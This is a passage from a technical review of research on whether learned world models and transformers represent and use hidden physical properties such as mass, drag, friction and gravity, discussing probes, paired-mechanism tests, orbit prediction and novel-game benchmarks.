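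Changing the property also has to affect the outcome, as Mehta and Baviskar found when they audited their earlier benchmark. They used collisions in the new test because a fixed force would leave some boxes still and send others out of the picture. For example, a 2 N push wouldn't move their heaviest, roughest box (0.75 kg, friction coefficient 0.32), which needs about 2.4 N to start sliding, but it would accelerate their lightest, smoothest box (0.15 kg, friction coefficient 0.12) at about 12 m/s².

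### PokeWorld's hidden properties

Tan and colleagues built a simulated environment, PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes one object around a flat arena. Each episode has its own mass m, drag coefficient γ and contact stiffness k, and none of them affects the object's appearance. The object's velocity v follows

m · dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w, with f_c = k · d^(3/2) · n.

Here f_c is the contact force from the finger, f_w is the force from a wall, d is how far the finger and object overlap, and n is the direction of contact. (The simulator also adds light damping during contact.)

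Drag, mass and stiffness have their effects at different moments. When the object glides freely, both forces are zero and the mass cancels, so its speed decays as e^(−γt). Over 0.8 seconds, or 16 time steps, it loses 33% of its speed at the lowest drag in the study and 96% at the highest. Mass determines how much a push changes the velocity. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the object, and has little effect on the motion afterwards.

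At each step, the environment records a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, touch readings and the commanded force. To find out how much these observations reveal about each physical property, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate the property from 16-step windows, using the true values as labels. The network's R² on new episodes is the *recovery reference*. If a world model scores far below it, some information in the observations is not available from the model.

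On windows with contact, the reference from all observations was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. The reference for drag was low because these windows rarely include a free glide. On pure glides, the network recovered drag from the images alone with an R² of 0.99.

A world model can exceed the reference. From images alone, the network had an R² of −0.03 for stiffness, while one of the world models reached 0.43. This is probably because the network's image input was a summary of the object's position and velocity, whereas the world model received full frames that also showed the finger.

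### Which properties become readable

Tan and colleagues trained world models that, like LeWorldModel, predict their own future latent states. Some models also received finger and touch readings as inputs, and some had to predict those readings. The table shows how well a linear probe read each property from the frozen models on windows with contact, averaged over three training runs.

| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
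|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger, touch | Latent states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Latent states, finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Latent states, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Latent states, finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger, touch | Latent states, finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Probes could read stiffness only from the models that had to predict touch. Receiving touch as an input did not help, even with a nonlinear probe. Tan and colleagues explain that encoding a property reduces the training loss only if the property changes the expected value of something the model must predict. Stiffness changes the force peak but hardly changes later images. In a further test with one training run per setting, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0 as they gradually reduced the weight of contact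 moments in the touch loss.

Training models to predict further ahead made position and velocity easier to decode. In one setting, models that predicted only the next latent state from images had an R² of 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the frame 16 steps later.

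The size of this improvement depended on the setting. With a weaker term to prevent collapse, next-step models already had an R² of 0.85 for position, and longer horizons raised it to 0.99. Part of the gain in the first setting may come from giving prediction more weight in the loss. Three next-step predictions with the same total weight gave an average R² of 0.34, with large differences between runs.

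### Forecasts that use a property, and forecasts that don't

Linear probes recovered drag weakly from all these models, at about a third of the recovery reference or less. Yet in the model that received and predicted every kind of reading, forecast free glides became shorter as drag increased, at almost the true rate (slope ratio 1.04), though they were somewhat too short overall. A weak linear probe result therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't use a property.

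Tan and colleagues gave another model extra training targets that directly reflect each physical property. One target was the drop in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which is proportional to drag. A probe could then read drag on free glides almost perfectly, but the model predicted longer glides as drag increased, when it should have predicted shorter ones.

A broader test of whether models use mass, stiffness, and drag compared three models, all of which also received the object's position and velocity. The mass test compared pushing an object at rest with commanding no force. The stiffness test compared pushing with pulling the finger back. In the drag test, the finger released a moving object.

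| Measure | Baseline | Extra targets | Given the true properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass, action-effect error | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stiffness, probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness, slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Stiffness, action-effect error | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Drag, probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
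| Drag, slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass almost five times as readable, but the forecasts still responded to it at less than a quarter of the true rate. The error in the predicted effect of a push didn't fall. All three models did worse on that measure than always predicting the average effect from the training data, which gives an error of 0.51. Stiffness was the exception, probably because the models had to predict the peak force itself.

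The release test also shows why the earlier observations matter. The model whose glide forecasts followed drag at a ratio of 1.04 scored between −0.06 and −0.01 on this test. The test starts while the finger is still touching the object, so the model may have seen too little gliding, or none, to infer the drag. Missing drag information can't fully explain the low score, because even the model that received the true drag reached only 0.55.

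To find the cause of the weak response to mass, Tan and colleagues then froze the models and trained new *heads*, the final layers that produce the forecast. On the model with extra targets, heads trained to match future latent states had an action-effect error of 0.34, while heads trained directly on the effect of the push had an error of 0.19. Giving the heads trained on latent states the true properties barely reduced their error (0.33). They conclude that the head's training objective limits the predicted effect more than the content of the latent states does.

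The errors support that conclusion better than the response to mass does. When they trained heads on the push effect using the baseline model, whose states reveal little about mass, the error was also 0.19, but the slope ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with extra targets. The heads also received the current state of the finger and the object, which probably explains much of the variation in a push's effect regardless of mass. A model needs both a suitable objective and states that contain information about mass. Training on action effects also requires running both actions from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot.

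*Causal World Models under Physical Parameter Shifts* (Lin and Sun, also 2026) separates knowledge of a parameter from its use in the same way, according to the related-work section of *FoLaSim*.

### A check on real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a dataset of real robots handling objects. RH20T has no labels for mass or friction, so they tested how well a probe could recover the force at the robot's wrist on tasks absent from training. The last column is the R² for force 0.4 seconds ahead.

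| Model | Current force | Future force |
|---|---|---|
| Images in, latent states out | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Images in, latent states, pose and force out | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose and force in, latent states out | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose and force in, latent states, pose and force out | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Same inputs, untrained network | 0.91 | 0.38 |

When a model received force as an input but didn't have to predict it, training removed information about force that an untrained network passes on. Requiring the model to predict force preserved that information. When predicting future force, the model trained this way matched a recurrent network trained on the raw sensor history (0.46) and beat a forecast that the force stays the same (0.31). Results for current force were similar on a second robot, in a single training run.

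The real data reproduce only part of the PokeWorld result. In simulation, training a model to predict touch from images alone made stiffness readable. On the real robot, training it to predict force from images alone didn't make force readable, and the model needed force as an input too. This check also doesn't test whether forecasts depend correctly on a hidden property.

The PokeWorld models are small, with about five million parameters, and the environment is two-dimensional. Larger models may make more properties readable without special targets.

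### Same shape with a different law

A model may recognise a robot by its shape and predict the motion it associates with that shape. To separate the two, *FoLaSim* distinguishes a mechanism's *form* (its appearance and how its parts connect) from its *law* (its inertia, the effects of gravity and friction, and how its motors act on it). The simulator produces two kinds of pairs:

- *Form twins* have the same form but different laws. For instance, the simulator makes every moving part 1.4 times as dense and scales friction to match. The mechanism swings freely exactly as before, because gravity and inertia grow together, but a given motor torque accelerates it only 71% as much.
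- *Law twins* have the same law but different forms. The simulator replaces each part of a robot with a plain box or ellipsoid that has the same mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation.

You can't tell a form twin's density from a video of it swinging freely, so a fair test has to show the motors at work and record their torque.

Gu and Yan, who built FoLaSim, asked a model to predict the motion of one mechanism and gave it an earlier episode from another mechanism as evidence. The other mechanism either looked different but followed the same law, or looked the same but followed a different law. A model that has learned to use the law should benefit more from the mechanism with the same law.

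Models that were given exact positions and told how the two mechanisms' coordinates correspond behaved this way. On planar mechanisms, evidence from a law twin reduced their errors from 7 to 34 thousandths of a radian to between 2 and 5 thousandths. On three simulated robots, errors were 4 to 11 times as large when the evidence came from a robot that looked the same but had a different density as when it came from a robot made of boxes with the right law.

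Four large video models did not adjust to a changed law. Gu and Yan measured the *response gain*, which compares the predicted change in motion with the true change at every moment:

g = Σ(Δŝ · Δs) / Σ(Δs)²,

where Δs is the true difference between the motions of two form twins and Δŝ is the predicted difference. If the true differences at three moments are 1, 2 and 3 degrees and the predicted ones are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the gain is 1.4/14, or 0.1. LingBot-VA, a model that generates video and robot actions together, had a gain near zero. The other three were also far from 1. Of the four, three accept earlier episodes as evidence, and all three benefited more from a mechanism that looked right than from one that had the right law.

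LingBot-VA also passed one test for the wrong reason. Its forecasts for law twins agreed closely, as correct forecasts should, but this was because they barely moved, and both were wrong.

These video models were not trained on such mechanisms, which look nothing like ordinary robot footage. Ctrl-World drew a robot arm across the picture, and another model, BWM, also added arms. The results show that the models can't be used for this purpose as released, but not how they would respond to a heavier payload on a robot from their training data.

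A model trained with fixed physical properties can learn to ignore evidence about them. Gu and Yan trained a small model on simulated robot arms with varied inertia and motors, and gave it 18 seconds of earlier motion from the arm it had to forecast. Its joint-angle error was 0.06° with that history, 0.27° with no history and 0.48° with another arm's history. Its forecasts reproduced 90% of the true change in motion between arms. The same network ignored the history when trained on a single arm.

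The model's input also has to include a signal that the property clearly affects. When Gu and Yan attached a 47 g wrench to a real robot arm, the arm's motion shifted by only 0.33° because the motors compensated. The load on the shoulder motor changed by 1.95% of its rated torque, about ten times the change from a 6 g block that barely affects the arm. A model that receives only positions would have little chance of inferring the wrench's weight.

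### A walking robot on a slippery floor

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, changed the friction under a simulated two-legged walker and measured whether the rollouts of a DreamerV3 world model changed too. They propose that world models continue positions and velocities smoothly without representing the forces behind them. Their measure, the *imagined kinematic-consistency error* (iKCE), is

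iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²,

where x̂ₜ is the predicted state at step t of a T-step rollout, and kin(x̂ₜ) is where the body would be one step later if it kept its velocity. In the main test, x̂ₜ was the height and vertical speed of the walker's body. A low iKCE doesn't mean that a rollout is accurate, since a model that always predicts constant velocity scores exactly 0. What matters is whether the iKCE changes with friction in the rollouts as it does in the simulator.

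Schäfer and colleagues varied friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The trained walker's reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth of normal friction. They then fitted a line to the logarithms of iKCE and friction, using 64-step sequences.

| Source and training friction | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, walker trained at normal friction | −0.220 | −0.301 to −0.142 |
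| World model, trained at normal friction | −0.009 | −0.096 to 0.082 |
| Simulator, walker trained at varied friction | −0.114 | −0.201 to −0.024 |
| World model, trained at varied friction | −0.026 | −0.123 to 0.076 |

A slope of −0.22 means that cutting friction to a tenth raises the iKCE by about two thirds. The model's slope was indistinguishable from zero, and two more training runs at normal friction gave the same result. A model trained only at normal friction could hardly have learned how friction changes walking, so the last row is the most informative. The model in that row trained on the whole range of friction and still showed no clear response.

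One reason to be cautious about this result is that the model received only five observations before each rollout, covering an eighth of a second, which is less than one walking cycle. A foot may not slip in that time, and then even a perfect model would have had to guess the friction. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose varying the number of observations from 5 to 64, or giving the model the friction directly.

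The measure may also be too coarse to detect a correct response. The world model's iKCE at normal friction was 0.0026, about 30 times the simulator's. In the simulator, going from high to low friction raised the iKCE by roughly 0.00004. The same increase would have raised the model's iKCE by less than 2%, well within the measurement uncertainty. In the varied-friction comparison, the difference between the simulator's slope and the model's was also not statistically clear. The results are consistent with a model that ignores friction, but they don't establish that the model could have inferred friction and failed to use it.

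### Letting the model explore first

*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the missing evidence by having a robot explore the test scene before the model makes a prediction. The robot's actions can be random as long as they produce contact or motion. A small network compresses the recording of this exploration into a single vector that describes the scene's physics, and the world model receives this vector at every step of its rollouts.

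Luo and colleagues train the network without physical labels. They group the training episodes by the physical settings that produced them, and for each prediction they draw the exploratory clip from a different episode in the same group. The two episodes share only the hidden physics, so the network can reduce its prediction error by extracting that physics from the clip.

The method was tested on 15 unseen settings in each of four simulated environments, with DINO-WM as the base model. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and true object positions, where 100% is perfect.

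| Environment | Hidden properties | Base model | With exploratory clip | With true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block's centre of mass | 51.5% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| Reacher | Damping in two joints | 32.6% | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| BeerPong | Energy a ball loses on a table | 27.7% | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| FetchSlide | Puck's mass, friction and air drag | 58.6% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

The clip closed most of the gap to a model that received the true values, and on Push-T it did better than that model. Giving the base model a longer memory helped less on Push-T and Reacher, and lowered the overlap in the other two environments. The rollouts began from a single frame, so most of that memory held the model's own predictions, which contain no new evidence about the scene.

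These gains are good evidence that the forecasts depend on the hidden properties, though they are averages over scenes, not slope ratios. Swapping in a clip from another scene, as Mehta and Baviskar did with their boxes, is a more direct check because the forecasts should get worse if the model uses the clip.

Planning improved too. The robot slid a puck to its target in 56% of 75 FetchSlide trials, compared with 27% with the base model. But better forecasts don't always lead to better plans. On Reacher, a version that received the raw exploratory frames had an overlap of 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for the version that received the compressed vector, but both succeeded in 61.3% of trials. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) found a similar mismatch when they changed the physical parameters of CartPole and Pendulum. The accuracy of a controller's model didn't predict how useful the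 model was for control. Their own controller was safe to use because it ignored its model whenever a reliability check failed.

### When the model is told the value

Some models receive the physical parameter as a number, so they don't have to infer it, but they can still use it wrongly. In Reacher, Luo and colleagues raised and lowered one joint's damping beyond its training range. The model given the true damping was more accurate inside the range but got much worse outside it. The model given the exploratory clip held up better.

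A network that learns from examples won't necessarily treat a parameter as a multiplier beyond the values it was trained on. Wang and colleagues dealt with this for gravity by building in the rule that force is proportional to the parameter. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026), by the same team, extends the approach to electromagnetic systems. Its model predicted the correct motion when the sign of the interaction was reversed, a case absent from its training data. It also handled new magnitudes, rates and strengths of gravity, as long as the parameter entered the law linearly.

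Training on a wider range of charge strengths did not measurably help in that study. The remaining error depended on which positions and velocities the new trajectory passed through, not on how far the parameter was from its training values. The model failed when the researchers changed a parameter whose role they had not built into it, but a version given the missing rule succeeded.

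## Can the model reuse its knowledge on a new question about the same physics?

Researchers can also keep the physics the same and change the question, instead of changing a puck's mass and having the model predict its path again. They give a trained model a few answers to a question it wasn't trained on, then check how it answers the remaining cases. A model that has learned how planets move, for example, should need only a few examples to learn how hard the sun pulls on them.

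Suppose a model predicts the motion of gliding pucks perfectly, and someone gives it the kinetic energies of ten pucks. If its latent states encode each puck's mass and speed, it can fit the right formula, half the mass times the speed squared. But predicting a frictionless glide doesn't require the mass, so the model may have discarded it. It could still fit the ten examples, for instance by using speed and colour, and then give the wrong energy for a repainted puck.

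### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine the answers to all other cases, so any learning method must favour some ways of completing the pattern over others. This preference is its *inductive bias*. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *inductive bias probe*, which tests whether a trained model favours completions that depend only on the true state of the world. Unlike the probes described earlier, it does not use the model's activations.

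The simplest version uses a world with a few possible states and yes-or-no answers. For example, the world might be five squares in a row, with a counter that starts on square 1. The model's input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on square 2, while "right, right, stay" ends on square 3. The researchers assign each square a random answer, 0 or 1, and *fine-tune* a copy of the model (continue its training) on 100 lists, each labelled with the answer for its final square. They collect the copy's answers for new lists, then repeat the procedure with 100 random assignments.

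If the model extrapolates from the counter's position, it will give the first two lists the same answer in every repetition. It will give the third list a different answer about half the time, because two random answers differ half the time. Two scores measure this:

- *Respecting state* (R-IB) = P(same answer | same state)
- *Distinguishing state* (D-IB) = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A test needs both, because a model that gives the same answer to every input respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states.

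Planets can be in infinitely many states, so the general version replaces "same answer" with a measure of how well the answer for one input predicts the answer for another across the fine-tuned copies. It compares the result with that of an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. The trained model's answers for two inputs should be close when the oracle's are.

The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter how the model encodes that state. But the tester has to propose the state in advance, so a low score shows only that the model doesn't extrapolate from that state.

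### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues used the probe to test whether a network that predicts planets' positions as well as Kepler did has also learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded each one as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences. The orbits are mostly ellipses, so each planet's distance from its sun varies, which makes it possible to distinguish force laws that fit the same circular orbit.

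The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a forecast that assumes nothing moves, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

The transformer did much worse on the inductive bias probe. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

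They also tested a question that Newton's theory answers directly, the gravitational force on a planet:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the recorded moments. Its predictions for the other moments were poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states predicted them well.

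To find out which rule the transformer was following, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then ran a *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not include distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

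The five formulas show that the transformer's force predictions don't follow any single simple law, let alone the right one. The transformer doesn't necessarily contain five laws of gravity, though, because a search of this kind returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law.

Missing information probably doesn't explain the transformer's failure. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a recording gives the transformer little information about one of the masses in the formula, while the oracle receives both. But Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. In the test on simulated systems, they supplied the true force at two moments for every test system, so only the effect of distance remained to be inferred. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable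 masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. It still produced a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

Knowing the law of gravity from text may not help a model apply it to a new question. In a small test, three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The prompt didn't identify the force values as forces, so the models first had to recognise that the question was about gravity.

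### Keeping just enough of the state

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on the row of squares and on Othello, a board game in which two players place discs and flip each other's. The Othello models trained on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves. All of them chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. The table shows their probe scores, with an untrained transformer for comparison.

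| Model | Squares, R-IB | Squares, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the row of squares, training made the transformer better at respecting state, but it still had the lowest scores of the five trained models. On Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at respecting state, and worse at distinguishing states.

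Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and all five models were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing such boards, just as a single reward doesn't require a model to distinguish two squares equally far from the exit of a maze.

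The models could still reuse much of what they had learned. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs, and compared them with untrained networks given the same examples. On that question, the transformer's accuracy was 96% with the earlier training and 75% without it. When the question was which half of the board holds more black discs, its accuracy was 97% with the earlier training and 86% without it. The earlier training helped all five types of network on all three questions.

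The apparent conflict between these gains and the probe scores arises because the probe is a harder task. It assigns every board an unrelated random answer, so a model has to identify the exact board. A model that represents the board only roughly can still count discs fairly well.

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores did better on the new questions, but their published scores imply the opposite. They give correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, without signs. They combine the two probe scores by dividing R-IB by 1 − D-IB. Among the trained models, the RNN has the best combined score, at 3.1, and the lowest accuracy on all three questions. Including the untrained networks strengthens the reverse relationship, mainly because of one outlier. The probe shows what a model extrapolates from, but this experiment doesn't show that it predicts success on other questions.

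### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit transformer failed because of how its developers represented the data and how much history they gave it. The paper simplifies the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues probed the released network and found that a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its representation with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a good map of positions, the network can't reliably calculate the distance that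 Newton's law requires. (The network may hold a better map in a form that a linear probe can't read. It does, after all, predict positions very accurately.)

In a simpler one-dimensional test, they found that the share of variation missing from the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the missing share by about 2.5, and doubling the data cuts it by slightly more than half.

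If the coordinates are supplied as ordinary numbers, the network doesn't need to learn a map, but small errors then accumulate quickly in rollouts and send planets into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, this version predicted better than the version with bins at every training set size.

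They then varied the *context*, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's law needs only two. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and a is the acceleration that gravity causes at rₜ, then approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a·Δt².

The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the networks: the force, which Newton's theory uses to predict motion, and the lengths and orientation of the ellipse, which Kepler's geometry uses.

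| Context | Force, R² | Ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from the last two. Someone choosing between the networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that looks less like Newton's model.

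This is good evidence that the amount of history affects which quantities are easy to read, but it has limits as a reply. First, linear probes don't show whether the model uses a quantity. This is a serious problem here because the equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. For example, if a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, with time steps of 0.2, and its current horizontal position is 1, its previous and next horizontal positions are both 0.980067. Adding those two, subtracting twice the current position and dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of −0.997, close to the true value of −1. A probe could therefore recover the force from any network whose activations hold two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next one.

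The simplified data also make the force easier to find. Every sun has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In the original data, the suns' masses varied tenfold, so a network with a context of only two positions could infer a planet's speed but not how strongly its sun attracted it.

Finally, reading a force from the network doesn't show that the network can reuse it. Showing that would require the original test, in which the model gets a few examples of the force and has to predict the rest.

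### Is Kepler's rule a shortcut?

Kepler's rule holds for any light planet in a closed orbit around any star, whatever its size, speed or starting point. That makes it a physical regularity, unlike the link between a puck's colour and its mass, which repainting the puck would break. But it applies more narrowly than Newton's law, because it fails when a second heavy body comes near, when a spacecraft fires its engine or when the force is not inverse-square.

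A sudden change in a planet's speed would distinguish the two kinds of model. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, taking 6.3 units of time per orbit, and a kick suddenly raises its speed to 1.2 in the same direction. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches a distance of 2.6 and takes 15.0 units of time. A model that continues the curve through the earlier points would keep the planet at a distance of 1. A model that works from the latest two positions has the information it needs to predict the new orbit once both positions come from after the kick. The new orbit is also within the range of shapes and sizes in Liu and colleagues' training data, so unfamiliar states wouldn't explain a failure. They speculate that only the force-based model would keep working far outside its training data.

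Ellipses don't fully explain the original transformer's failure, either. An orbit's semi-major axis A (half its longest width) and period T are enough to calculate the acceleration at distance r, which is 4π²A³/(T²r²), without knowing either mass. A model with a good version of Kepler's rule would therefore have enough information to learn the force from examples. The transformer's poor force predictions suggest that what it had learned was hard to reuse even for this task.

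Building some of the physics into a model helps. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that then recovered the law of gravity from orbits. The model in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* has a built-in physical framework and learned a nonlinear material law from data. It then predicted the effect of a new intervention 2 to 17 times better than a linear model did.

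### Towers of blocks

The same question arises for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on pictures of simulated towers of two to four blocks. One task was to judge whether a tower would stand. In another, the top block was off-centre and the model had to say how far to move it. In two more, a block lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model had to move it sideways to the tower's centre line in one task and lift it onto the top in the other.

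Some copies of the model learned by trial and error, with a reward from the simulator, and others learned from examples of correct answers. The researchers expected trial and error to produce knowledge that carries over better to new questions, as it seems to in children. The table shows the scores of copies trained only to centre the top block.

| Test | Best possible | Trial and error | Correct examples |
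|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the top block (the training task) | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Judge whether a tower stands | 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Centre a block on the floor | 20 | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Lift a block onto the tower | 20 | −0.54 | −0.58 |

Training on the top block helped somewhat on the yes-or-no task, where guessing would give 0.5. But the models could not centre a block on the floor, which is the same task with larger distances. Copies trained to judge stability did little better than chance on photographs of real wooden towers, with 60% correct after trial and error and 59% after training on examples, and people did better. Across the tasks, trial and error had no clear advantage over training on examples.

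Some of the low scores reflect errors in the answer's format more than errors in the physics. A copy trained by trial and error to lift blocks scored only 5.4 on moving them sideways, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task required one. Counting only valid answers raised its score to 12.8.

Linear probes could read a tower's stability and the top block's offset from the model even before this training. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that a few pixels near the middle of the image are enough to determine stability, so the probe result may be weak evidence about the model. Either way, the model had the information it needed for the new tasks but didn't use it.

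An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed one clearer sign of reuse. After it had learned to centre the top block, it showed no transfer between that task and judging stability when it got no new examples. But when the researchers gave it a few steps of training on judging stability, it reached high accuracy faster than a copy without the earlier training. A test with no new examples can therefore miss knowledge that speeds up later learning.

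### Reuse between machines

The paired mechanisms in *FoLaSim* provide stronger evidence of reuse. Observing a different-looking mechanism with the same law had improved the models' predictions, and Gu and Yan also tested whether it improved decisions. A planner used each model's forecasts to choose among 64 pushes, and the simulator calculated how much worse the chosen push was than the best one. Observing the mechanism with the same law reduced this loss by a factor of 16 for one type of model and 170 for another. Observing a mechanism with a different law led to worse choices than having no observations.

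But a model can transfer usefully without following a single law. Gu and Yan fitted one law to a model's forecasts under two kinds of motor control, then applied it to the model's forecasts under two other kinds of input. The law left 0.38 newton-metres of torque unexplained, compared with 0.0083 for data from the simulator. The model's trajectories were off by only 0.003 radians, or about 0.2°. Like the orbit transformer, the model behaved as if different laws applied to different questions, although its answers were far more accurate.

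Training data also mattered. For models that work from images, varying a mechanism's density without changing its appearance taught them to respond to physical evidence. Pairing mechanisms that look different but follow the same law then made evidence from one mechanism as useful for the other as the other's own evidence. Another model, trained on simulated arms, transferred to a real arm without further training, and the commands it selected reduced the measured control cost of three reaching tasks by 23%.

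### Games with unknown rules

A model can train on so much data that few questions are really new to it. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing models on games whose rules, objects or goals they have to discover by playing. The games should be easy for people to learn, and developers should keep producing new ones because each game stops being new once models have trained on it. The main score compares how much play a model and a person need to become competent.

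For physics, their most relevant suggestion is to train a model on several games that share the same gravity and momentum, then test it on another game with the same laws but new objects and goals. A model that has learned the laws should need less practice on the new game. They also point to the existing Virtual Tools Game, in which the player picks one of several objects and drops it so that a ball ends up in a bin. People solve these puzzles quickly using what they already know about falling objects.

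A system might adapt quickly without any world model. To reduce this risk, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, ask several kinds of question about the same environment. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. In one of them, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. The player first explores without any goal or reward, then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules have changed, or plan how to reach a target arrangement. In the study, 517 people did substantially better than five leading AI models. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and updated their beliefs.

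Newer models have closed the gap on a related benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which also makes players work out the rules and goals. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the connecting software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and used them to plan. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software, but the software only gave the model a fuller record of its own reasoning and did not supply any rules.

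These results show that a model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works well enough to act in it. They aren't direct evidence of physical knowledge, because the games have their own abstract rules. A test of physical knowledge would need a control, such as a second version of the new game in which gravity points sideways. A model that reuses what it learned about gravity should learn the ordinary version faster than an untrained copy, and should lose much of that advantage when gravity points sideways.

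## How do large video models do on physics benchmarks?

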